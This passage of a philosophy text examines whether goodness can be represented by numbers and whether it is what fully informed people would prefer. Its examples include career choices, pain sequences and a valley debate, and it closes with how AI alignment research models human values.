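Broome's formula assumes that every outcome has some degree of goodness. Whether such degrees exist depends on whether betterness meets the conditions of a representation theorem, and philosophers have offered apparent counterexamples to three of these conditions, namely completeness, transitivity and continuity. A person whose preferences break one of them may be undecided or confused. But if betterness itself breaks one, even someone who knew everything about value might be unable to represent betterness by giving each outcome a single number.

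### Two careers and ten dollars

Suppose a young woman would do equally well as a clarinettist or as a lawyer. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this choice in the 1980s to argue that betterness is incomplete, and Ruth Chang later added a pay rise of ten dollars. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, set out the general form of this small-improvement argument. Applied to the two careers, its premises are:

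1. The clarinet career is not better than the law career, and the law career is not better than the clarinet career.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is still not better than the law career.

It follows that the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the clarinet career would also be better than the law career, including the clarinet career with the extra ten dollars, contrary to premise 3. Since neither career is better and they aren't equally good, neither is at least as good as the other, which violates completeness. No assignment of numbers fits the premises either. By premise 1, the two careers must have the same number, and by premise 2, the better-paid clarinet career must have a higher one. Its number would then be higher than the law career's,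 contrary to premise 3.

The same is true of the valley. If someone cannot say whether the hospital or the forest is better, adding a parking space to the hospital is unlikely to settle the question.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. He thought some incomparability is part of human relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month. Raz thought a person has to regard companionship and money as incomparable to have that sort of companionship at all. He did not think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this seems to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

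Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a hack, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hack, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

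Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on vagueness. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but anyone who applies that principle repeatedly will end up calling a single grain a heap. If "comparable" is vague, Chang's small steps are no more reliable. Chang denies that it is vague, but Elson argues that her defence fails.

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity differently, using a fitting-attitude account. On his view, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. Two fully informed people could then choose different careers without either making a mistake. Dorr and colleagues find a flaw in his definitions. Reason might require someone either to prefer the law career or to be indifferent, without requiring one of these in particular. By Rabinowicz's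 definitions, the law career would then be at least as good as the clarinet career, and not the other way round, yet it would not be better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this, though it will sound like a contradiction to most people.

Broome thinks hard comparisons are hard because "better" is vague. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he first compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. The colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those near the purple end definitely aren't, but for some in the middle there is no definite answer. He then applies this to a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between staying in occupied France with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is safe and he will be of great use, while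 staying is definitely better if he will probably die on the way. For a range of cases in between, neither is definitely better.

On Broome's analysis, a vague word has many permissible precise meanings, and a claim is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Each precise meaning of "better" draws a sharp line somewhere in the zone, so completeness can hold on every one of them even though no one can say which option is better. Premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument would then be mistakes, made by inferring that neither career is better from the fact that neither is definitely better.

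Broome once thought he could prove that vagueness rules out incomparability. His proof relied on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Elson has since persuaded him that the principle is false. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and otherwise doesn't mind where he goes. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France is not definitely not better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. France is better than Ireland only if it counts as large, so it must definitely be large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, contradicting the first result.

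Broome now relies more on an argument from gradation. As the journey gets safer, the case for leaving seems to grow steadily stronger. Vagueness explains why, since leaving is better on more and more of the precise meanings of "better". If options in the middle of the zone were truly incomparable, every journey there would have the same status, definitely neither better nor worse than staying. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

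Chang replies that vagueness leaves too little to argue about. If two people disagree over whether a man with thinning hair is bald, they can agree to draw the line somewhere, and nothing of substance remains. The student can't settle his question by deciding to use "better" in a way that favours leaving. Dorr and colleagues answer with a long row of careers, alternating between music and law. The careers improve from dreadful to splendid in steps so small that none seems better or worse than its neighbour. Somewhere in the row, a career that isn't good must sit next to one that is, since the dreadful careers aren't good and the splendid ones are. Yet it seems wrong to say this of any particular pair. Our reluctance to say it surely comes from the vagueness of "good career", and it feels much like our reluctance to say which of two neighbours is better. That weakens Chang's reply, though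 it doesn't show that every hard comparison is vague.

### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues also argue directly for completeness, which they claim is part of the logic of every comparative in English, as long as the word applies to both things in the same sense. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, people infer at once that Kyle's is better. That inference would be invalid if the papers could be incomparable, since then neither would be as good as the other.

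Another of their arguments starts from the seemingly indisputable principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. In a series of clarinet careers, each paying ten dollars more than the last, some at the bottom are not good and some at the top are, so somewhere a career that is not good comes just before one that is. Someone who believes in incomparability should expect some law career to be incomparable with both. But if that law career is good, it is better than the lower clarinet career, and if it isn't good, the upper clarinet career is better than it. So no law career can be incomparable with both, although the reasons for expecting one are as strong here as anywhere else in the series. The same argument applies to the line between good and very good, and to every other line that people might draw.

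*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments built on this principle. Defenders of full comparability have to accept that a single cent can decide whether a career is good. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is no stranger than the sharp cutoff that a vague word like "bald" must have if every man is either bald or not bald. They also allow that someone could coin a new word for a relation that leaves some pairs unranked. Their evidence is about what "better" means, so a critic could accept all of it and still ask whether such a relation is a better guide to choice.

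### Improvements that end in something worse

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity because of sequences like this one of thirty ordeals. The first is a mild headache that lasts about 537 million years. Each later ordeal lasts half as long as the one before but is slightly more painful, and the last is a year of torture.

Each step seems to be an improvement, because halving the time in pain appears well worth a slight increase in intensity. But the year of torture seems worse than the headache. If all these judgements are true, betterness is not transitive, and no utility function can represent it. The function would have to give each ordeal a higher number than the one before, but give the thirtieth a lower number than the first.

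One response is to accept that the torture is better. Nobody can imagine 537 million years of anything, so perhaps we fail to appreciate how bad such a headache would be. Another is to deny that every step is an improvement. Derek Parfit thought that when two ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, there are no precise truths about which is worse. He also constructed a similar sequence of populations, each much larger than the one before and slightly worse off, ending with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that somewhere in such a sequence two neighbours are on a par. Since neither is better, transitivity no longer leads to the conclusion that the last population is better than the first.

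This works only if, at some step in the pain sequence, the milder ordeal never becomes worse than the slightly more intense one, however long it lasts. Otherwise Rachels and Temkin could restore the chain by lengthening the milder ordeal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang admits that parity does not generally survive such changes, since a large enough rise in salary would make one of two careers better, but she thinks it plausible that it does in these sequences.

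Vagueness could explain this without stubborn parity. Under every precise meaning of "better", at least one of the 29 steps is not an improvement, but which step fails depends on the meaning. Each step is then an improvement under most meanings, which would explain why it looks like one on its own.

Dorr and colleagues think transitivity has far more support than the supposed counterexamples. They borrow an example in which someone invents the word "glof" and truly says that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. We know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. They grant that Rachels and Temkin understand what they are saying, so this is a real disagreement about value as well as logic. The sequence is weak evidence against transitivity because there are other ways to explain it, though each requires giving up a judgement that most people find natural.

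### When one value always comes first

An ordering can be complete and transitive and still have no utility function. Suppose there are two kinds of value, and any gain in the higher kind outweighs any gain in the lower, as one might read Max Scheler's ranking of values. We can describe each outcome by a pair of real numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the amount of the higher value and *b* the amount of the lower. The outcome with the larger *a* is better, and *b* only breaks ties. Mathematicians call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

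Such an ordering violates the continuity axiom. Suppose (1, 0) is better than (0, 1), which is better than (0, 0). Continuity requires some chance of (1, 0), with (0, 0) otherwise, that is exactly as good as getting (0, 1) for certain. But if the higher value comes first in lotteries too, any chance of (1, 0), even one in a billion, is better than a certain (0, 1).

Nor can any function assign real numbers to all the pairs in the right order, even if we ignore lotteries. The economist Gérard Debreu used this example in 1954. The proof supposes that there is such a function, *u*, and derives a contradiction:

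1. For every real number *a*, the outcome (*a*, 1) is better than (*a*, 0), so *u*(*a*, 1) is greater than *u*(*a*, 0).
2. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, which is a fraction of whole numbers. So for each *a* we can choose a rational number *q*(*a*) between *u*(*a*, 0) and *u*(*a*, 1).
3. If *a* is less than *c*, then (*c*, 0) is better than (*a*, 1), so the whole interval belonging to *c* lies above the interval belonging to *a*. Therefore *q*(*a*) and *q*(*c*) are different.
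4. So every real number has a rational number of its own.

There are not enough rational numbers for this. We can arrange all the fractions in a single list, for example by the sum of numerator and denominator, smallest first, but no list can contain all the real numbers. Given any list of them, we can write down a decimal that is missing from it by using only the digits 4 and 5 and making the decimal differ from the first number in the first decimal place, from the second number in the second place, and so on.

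The obstacle disappears if the options are countable, meaning that they can be put in a list. We can give the first option in the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and define each option's utility as the total weight of all the options it is at least as good as. The earlier proof for finite rankings then carries over, with weights in place of a count. The weights shrink fast enough that no total exceeds 1, even if the list never ends.

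Every option that anyone can describe has a finite description, and there are only countably many finite descriptions. So any complete and transitive ranking of describable options has a utility function, even if some values always take priority over others. This result doesn't cover all infinite streams of welfare, because most of them have no finite description. The proof also guarantees only that suitable numbers exist, without providing a way to find them.

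Someone who believes that one value always comes first can rank outcomes with numbers but cannot evaluate gambles by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. A one-in-ten chance of (1, 0), with (0, 0) otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.1. That is less than the 0.5 for (0, 1), although the lexical rule ranks the gamble higher because it offers some chance of the first value. Other numbers fail in the same way once the chance is small enough.

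### Several numbers instead of one

If completeness fails but transitivity holds, betterness is a partial order, with some pairs unranked. We can represent it with several utility functions at once. Suppose the clarinet career scores 8 for music and 3 for security, the law career scores 4 and 7, and ten dollars adds 0.01 to security. Suppose also that we can say only that music's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to security.

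| Career | Music weighted 0.6 | Music weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinettist | 6.000 | 5.000 |
| Clarinettist with $10 more | 6.004 | 5.006 |
| Lawyer | 5.200 | 5.800 |

We can call one career better than another if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The ten dollars then makes the clarinet career better, but neither version of it is better or worse than the law career. This definition therefore makes all three premises of the small-improvement argument true.

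We can also read the same table in Broome's way, taking each column as a precise meaning of "better". The law career is then better on one of these meanings but not definitely better. So we can't tell from the table's fit with our judgements whether betterness has real gaps or is merely vague.

This method works for any transitive relation in which everything is at least as good as itself. Each option *z* has a function that assigns 1 to every option at least as good as *z* and 0 to all the others. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity *x* gets a 1 from every function that gives *y* a 1, so *x* scores at least as high as *y* on every function. Conversely, if *x* scores at least as high as *y* on every function, it does so on the function for *y*, which gives *y* a 1. So *x* also gets a 1 from that function, which means *x* is at least as good as *y*. Even the lexical ordering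 of all pairs of real numbers can be represented this way, though it uses infinitely many functions.

A vector of values is a list of numbers for each option, such as its scores for music and security. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that an option is better overall if it beats its rival on one dimension and at least matches it on every other. This principle alone leaves many pairs unranked, and adding a lexical rule or a range of permissible weights settles more of them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list vector and interval utilities among the tools for modelling people's incomplete preferences. An interval can lose information. The clarinet career would get the interval from 5 to 6, and the same career with ten dollars more pay would get 5.006 to 6.004. If one option is better only when its whole interval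 lies above the other's, the extra ten dollars no longer counts as an improvement.

Choosing with several utility functions is harder than choosing with one, as a case adapted from Caspar Hare shows. The young woman must choose between two gambles on the same coin toss. The first gives her the clarinet career on heads and the law career on tails, with an extra ten dollars either way. The second gives her the law career on heads and the clarinet career on tails, without the extra money. The first gamble has the higher expected utility on every function, because it offers the same even chance of each career plus ten dollars. But however the coin lands, its outcome is not better than what the second gamble would have given her. Hare thinks she should choose the first gamble, though philosophers still dispute this.

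Gaps can also lead her through a series of choices that leaves her worse off. She might choose music, switch to law and later switch to a music career slightly worse than her first, without ever picking an option worse than the one she gives up. Broome once suggested that in choosing law over music, she also rejects any lesser music career, so she should stand by that choice unless she disowns it.

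If transitivity fails, adding more utility functions doesn't help, because whenever *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* on every function, *x* also beats *z* on every function. We would instead have to assign a number to each pair of outcomes, positive if the first is better and negative if it is worse. For the thirty ordeals, that means 435 numbers.

### Does a missing number call for a special faculty?

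A computer could compare options even if no single number can capture how good they are. A short program could apply the rule for the two careers and report that neither is better, compare two outcomes lexically, or look up a pair of ordeals in the table of 435. So the lack of a single number doesn't show that people need some way other than calculation to discover what is better.

Family trees have the same structure as the careers. A woman's mother is her ancestor, but her neighbour is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of either of them. Giving each person a single number could not represent who is descended from whom, for the same reason that it could not represent the value of the careers. Yet anyone can work out who is descended from whom from birth records, without any special intuition.

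To show that people have a special faculty, the argument needs another premise, such as that they reach correct judgments about value that no reasoning from ordinary evidence could produce. The small-improvement argument does not support that premise. If Raz is right, neither career is better, so even a perfect faculty could not identify a better one. Chang suggests that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so create a reason to stick to it. This commitment is an act of will and doesn't require her to see any further value in the option she picks.

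Full comparability arguably leaves more for a faculty beyond computation to discover. If Dorr and colleagues are right, there is always a fact about which career is better, down to the last cent, and in many cases nobody knows how to find it. Some believers in intuition may welcome full comparability for this reason. Donald Regan has defended it for the kind of goodness Moore had in mind, arguing that practical reason requires it.

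The table of careers only works because someone has already decided that music deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A defender of value perception might say that people simply see that 0.9 would be too much. But someone would also have to know the correct weight if it were exactly 0.5 and every career had a single number, so the question of how people know it arises in both cases.

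## Is the good what people would prefer if they were fully informed?

On the preference account, music deserves whatever weight the young woman choosing a career would give it. This is plausible only if she knows what the two careers are like. She may imagine a clarinettist's life as one concert after another, without knowing how much of it is spent teaching beginners and driving between towns. Many philosophers who base the good on preferences therefore look to the preferences people would have if they knew more.

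### The trouble with actual preferences

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples in which what an uninformed person wants differs from what would be good for them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A man who has never tasted pineapple has no desire to try it, though he would love it.

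More information would help both of them, but it might not help an addict. A gambler may know exactly what another evening at the casino will cost him and still want to go. Hardship can also distort what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who observed that preferences adapt to what is available. A family that has lived in the valley for generations without a doctor might think of a ruined hip at fifty as ordinary bad luck and prefer a bus shelter to a hospital. If their ranking determined what was good for them, the county could make a hospital less valuable to them just by neglecting them for long enough.

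Even a clear-headed person's preference ranking may fail to measure her welfare. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists use a single ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up what she thinks should be done and describe what she actually does. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen's main example of the difference was commitment. If news of torture makes you ill and you act to stop it, you act from what Sen called sympathy, because your own welfare is at stake. If the news leaves you no worse off but you act because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment, perhaps making yourself worse off. Suppose Ines is healthy and walks in the forest every day, but votes for the hospital because she thinks the county owes it to the sick. Her vote shows what she thinks should be done, while a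 ranking by her own welfare would put the forest first. Sen pointed out that defining preference by choice hides this difference, because an egoist and a "raving altruist" both count as maximising their own utility if they choose consistently.

### What informed people would want

Sobel traces the informed version of the account to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, apart from moral considerations, that option is better for her. Henry Sidgwick later asked what a person would desire if she had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get what she desired.

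In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they can affect her. Brandt counted the desires that survive this process as rational. A gambler who repeatedly thought about his bank statements in this way might lose the urge to play, but if the urge survived, it would count as rational.

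Brandt's procedure also allows changes in desire that don't look like improvements. A patient who kept watching a vivid, accurate film of the operation she needs might lose all desire to have it. A fact can change a desire by helping someone understand what she wants, or merely by making her feel sick. Loeb (1995) argues that theories of this kind can't explain why informed desires deserve more trust, because they are based only on the effects information would have on desires.

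Peter Railton proposed a different test in 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) formulates it as the claim that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. This can differ from what the informed self would want for itself. A fully informed Ines would have no wish to read about beech trees, since she would have nothing left to learn, but she might well want the actual Ines to read about them. Shemmer objects that the informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. I must be able to come to want it rationally, and that depends on what the informed self could reliably tell me. So there may be things that would benefit me but that my informed self could not reasonably want me to want.

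Brandt's and Railton's tests, as critics usually discuss them, concern what is good for a particular person. But a fully informed doctor might choose to work in an epidemic that will probably kill him, and it would be odd to conclude that dying is good for him. Sobel says defenders have long accepted that only some informed desires bear on a person's own good, but have found it difficult to say which. To judge what is better overall, rather than for one person, they would also need a way to combine what is good for different people.

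In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) held that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be inclined to value it in ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. The theory resembles a familiar account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of observer in certain conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. A thoughtful addict may therefore crave a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he did not crave it. Michael Smith later objected that followers of Hume have no good reason to give such second-order desires more authority than whichever desire is stronger.

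On Lewis's theory, people can be wrong about value, since they can be wrong about what they would value if they imagined it fully. He denied that different things would have been values if human beings had had different dispositions, but admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. Suppose that everyone in some other world, after the fullest reflection, would value cruelty. We can still call their cruelty bad, because "we" in Lewis's definition refers to us. But they could use the same definition to call it good, and nothing in the theory would show that our dispositions are better than theirs.

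### Can one person compare every life?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices that would change the person who makes them, such as the choice between a religious life and a secular one. Each life would lead her to love and hate different things. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) explains why this is harder than choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Your tastes will be the same whichever flavour you eat, but someone deciding whether to spend her life in sympathetic attention to others or in "resolute obtuseness" is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to let die. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be able to become either sort of person, and Rosati doubts that such an advisor would have enough personality of her own left to prefer one of them.

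Sobel raised a similar difficulty in 1994, using first kisses as an example. To compare every first kiss a person might have had, the advisor would need to know what each would be like. If she experienced them one after another, the second would no longer be a first kiss. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, considers an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next. She could judge each life from the inside, but her judgements might conflict, and she would need a further rule for weighing them.

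Perhaps the advisor doesn't need to live the lives. A novelist can describe jealousy she has never felt, and a detailed enough description might tell the advisor all she needs to know. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests weakening "fully informed" to mean knowing everything the person herself is capable of knowing. Some pairs of lives might then have no ranking, but a preference account can allow that.

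Gwern prefers to let the advisor make mistakes, since we don't expect perfection from anyone else who judges lives. This is sensible for a counsellor estimating what would be good for a client, but it works less well for a definition of the good. If the good is whatever the advisor would prefer, she can be wrong about what a life would be like, but not about which life is better, because her preference determines that. Anyone who says she sometimes prefers the worse life, even though she understands both, has given up the definition.

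Rosati has another objection, which applies even if the advisor is possible. She thinks that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and the advisor may care about quite different things. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how they feel, but the woman lacks empathy, so the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

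Sobel thinks information doesn't have to alienate people in this way. Travellers ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because it might lead to desires you don't have yet. If you would like butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, it suits you already. That seems right when information brings out tastes a person already has, but it doesn't help with the tactless woman if she would have to become a different sort of person before she could want what her advisor wants for her.

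### Why should idealised preferences count?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles these philosophers to move from actual desires to idealised ones. In his main example, which Sobel quotes, it makes sense to charge a watch's battery before relying on it because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and you would have no such reason to charge it. Similarly, informing people before consulting their desires makes sense if those desires are evidence of what is good, but on a preference account the desires are supposed to make things good.

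A defender could say that informed desires give better answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could be made to give the same answers, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Lewis had appealed to ordinary practice, since people unsure whether something is good often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

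Enoch allows that a philosopher can avoid his objection by saying that ordinary thought about value is confused and offering informed preference as an improved replacement. Sobel points out that several of the view's best-known defenders, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, presented their theories this way, so Enoch's conclusion is narrower than it first appears. But a replacement theory does not explain what people were asking when they asked whether the hospital or the forest was better.

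Sobel's own answer is that the facts we need to get right are about what the options would be like, and those facts aren't evaluative. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing itself. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage different from the one she would get. Sobel compares the idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between samples and vary the order, and they can do this without knowing which flavour should win. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to give answers chosen in advance would be unlikely to base it on an advisor whose wishes are so hard to discover.

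Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does explain why accurate information matters without presupposing facts about value, but his explanation doesn't justify correcting preferences in any other way. The gambler may already have an accurate picture of the casino, and the family without a doctor might still want the bus shelter after spending a month near a good clinic. If we discount their preferences anyway, we need a different reason, such as that people should be free of compulsion or should expect more for themselves.

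Some welfare economists exclude choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, and other theorists "launder" preferences to remove biases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these theorists have to bring in standards from elsewhere, because a preference ordering cannot determine which conditions to exclude or what counts as full information.

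Smith (1989), in a paper from the same symposium as Lewis's and with the same title, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, brought in such standards openly. He proposed that an act is right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating according to principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. One candidate is that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable, other things being equal. Smith compared such principles with the rules of arithmetic, which people also follow without deeper justification. If there are valid principles of this kind, his theory has a better answer to cruelty than Lewis's. But a principle about what is desirable is already a claim about value, and someone has to know that it is true.

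The result also depends on how preferences are idealised. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith says the idealised view has been something like his best guess about ethics, but he worries that it is circular and indeterminate. Ines might prefer the forest if she spent a year walking in it and then visited the hospital wards, but prefer the hospital if she visited the wards first. Unless all reasonable procedures lead to the same preferences, the question of what she would want if fully informed may not have a single answer.

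### Moore's open question

Moore thought he could refute every theory of this kind at once. Applied to informed preference, his open question argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means "what people would prefer if they were fully informed".
2. Then the question "Is what people would prefer if they were fully informed good?" means the same as "Is what people would prefer if they were fully informed what they would prefer if they were fully informed?"
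3. Nobody who understands the second question can doubt that the answer is yes.
4. Someone who understands the first question can sensibly doubt it.
5. So the two questions differ in meaning, and the definition is false.
6. Therefore goodness is not the same thing as being what fully informed people would prefer.

The standard reply is that step 6 does not follow from step 5. Before anyone discovered that water is H₂O, people could sensibly have wondered whether it was, because "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning. Goodness and informed preference could likewise be the same thing even though the terms differ in meaning.

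This reply is not enough for Lewis, who offered his theory as an analytic definition, supposed to be true because of what "value" means. He has to reject step 4 as a test of meaning, and there is a good case for doing so. People who use the word "knowledge" correctly can still wonder whether any proposed definition of it is correct. If that were enough to refute a definition, people could never learn anything new from the definition of a common word they already use.

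So Moore's argument is not a proof, but his opponents still need evidence that the good is what fully informed people would prefer. Chemists had this kind of evidence for water, because the structure of H₂O explains why water freezes, boils and dissolves salt. Defenders of informed preference can say that their theory explains why people care about what is good, and why they trust their desires more once they have tried something. Moore could explain the second fact by saying that experience helps people see what is good. This is the same dispute as the one about the watch, and Moore's question does not settle it.

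### The demon who wants admiration

Fitting-attitude accounts lie between Moore's view and the preference account. Like preference accounts, they tie goodness to people's attitudes, but on these accounts something is good if it is fitting to favour it, even if well-informed people would not. If everyone reflected carefully and came to love cruelty, cruelty would still not be good, because their love would not be fitting.

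One might say that an attitude is "fitting" when there is reason to have it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen tested this idea in 2004 by imagining an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you admire him. The threat gives you an excellent reason to admire him, but he isn't admirable. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, a problem that *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing* (D'Arms 2014) also discusses.

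A natural reply is that the threat is a reason to make yourself admire the demon, perhaps by hypnosis, but not a reason to admire him, because only features of the demon himself could be reasons for admiration. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen anticipated this reply. Their demon demands to be admired precisely for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't admire him. That determination is one of his own features, so the reply still needs an explanation of why it is the wrong kind of reason.

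The demon is also a problem for theories based on idealised preferences. Suppose he threatens to hurt Ines unless she wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. Her fully informed self, who knows about the threat, would want her to want the mud. By Railton's test, as Shemmer states it, the mud is then good for her. Lewis's theory has a similar problem, because anyone who fully imagined the threat would want to want the mud. More information makes this problem worse. Both theories could exclude desires that people want only because having them is useful, but their defenders would then have to explain which desires are appropriate responses to the mud itself.

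One way to avoid the demon problem is to treat fittingness as a basic notion. A joke told at a funeral can be funny even when laughing at it would be cruel. The mourners then have a strong reason not to laugh, but amusement still fits the joke. Similarly, fear fits danger even if a climber would be safer without it, and admiration would not fit the demon even if admiring it would save your life.

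To apply the account, people have to know which attitudes are fitting. If admiration fits someone because she is good, the account is circular. If it fits because an ideal observer would admire her, Enoch's question applies again, and so does the demon objection, since the demon can threaten ideal observers too. If fittingness is basic, the account replaces the question of how we know what is good with the question of how we know what fits, and a defender of value perception can say that people are directly aware of what fits.

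This doesn't mean they need a special faculty, though. Fear is fitting when something is likely to cause harm, and an engineer can work out from measurements whether a bridge is dangerous. Admiration might fit skill, courage and generosity, which people can often recognise from what someone does. Preference is the hardest case, and it is the attitude that bears most directly on general value. Preferring the hospital to the forest is fitting if the hospital is better, but no simple description like "likely to cause harm" covers every case of one thing being better than another.

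### Rankings without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it means only that one thing ranks above another. They contrast it with thick concepts such as beauty, humour and health, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. On their view, people construct preferences from reasons that involve thick concepts, so a theory that starts with preferences leaves those reasons out.

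Suppose Ines and a builder called Tom both rank the hospital first, the forest second and the car park third. Ines wants sick people to get help quickly. Tom hopes to win a large building contract and likes walking under trees. Then someone proposes a mobile clinic that would need no new building and leave the forest alone. Ines may rank it first, while Tom puts it last. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their identical rankings without knowing their reasons.

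A defender of orderings can reply that the original lists were too short, and that the two rankings would differ if they covered every possible outcome, including the clinic. That is true, but nobody could write down such a ranking. Edelman and colleagues point out that a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, she has to pick the relevant ones, such as choices between telling the truth and being kind, and she can't do that unless she already understands what integrity is.

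Even a complete ranking of preferences would not show whether any of them was justified. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, one group in a community defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech because it puts dignity and safety first. The groups can criticise each other's reasons and perhaps come to agree, but their rankings leave out those reasons, so the dispute looks like a difference in taste. Similarly, a record of preferences can show that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but not that this change was progress.

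Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, commonly use preferences as data. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on the subject and found that most relied heavily on preferences and did not define values. The finding covers only those papers, which the researchers chose partly for their citation counts. It doesn't show that relying on preferences is wrong, but the argument about reasons gives some grounds for thinking that preferences leave out something important.

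### Putting the reasons into the mathematics

The obvious remedy is to represent the reasons as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions with three stages, called evaluate, commensurate and decide. In the valley example, a person in the first stage might use one procedure to estimate how many lives the hospital would save and another to estimate how many species would lose their habitat. In the second stage, the person weighs these results against each other as far as they are willing to, which may leave some options unranked. In the third, they choose an action. A utility function could summarise some of the results, but the model also records how the person reached them.

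Computer scientists have also found ways to represent disputes. In a framework that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, each argument is a point in a diagram, and an arrow shows that one argument attacks another. Suppose the debate about the valley contains these arguments:

- Hospital: the county should build the hospital, because the nearest one is an hour away.
- Helicopter: a helicopter could make the journey in ten minutes, so the hospital isn't needed.
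- Fog: helicopters can't fly in the valley for much of the winter.

Fog attacks Helicopter, and Helicopter attacks Hospital. A program can start by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It accepts Fog, rejects Helicopter and accepts Hospital.

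A fourth argument, Forest, is that the county should protect the beeches because nobody can replace an ancient forest. The county has money for only one project, so Forest and Hospital attack each other. The program still accepts Fog and rejects Helicopter, but it can't use the same rule to choose between Forest and Hospital. It can report two defensible positions, one containing Fog and Hospital and the other Fog and Forest. This result gives more information than an ordering because it shows why each position is defensible, and an algorithm can still compute it.

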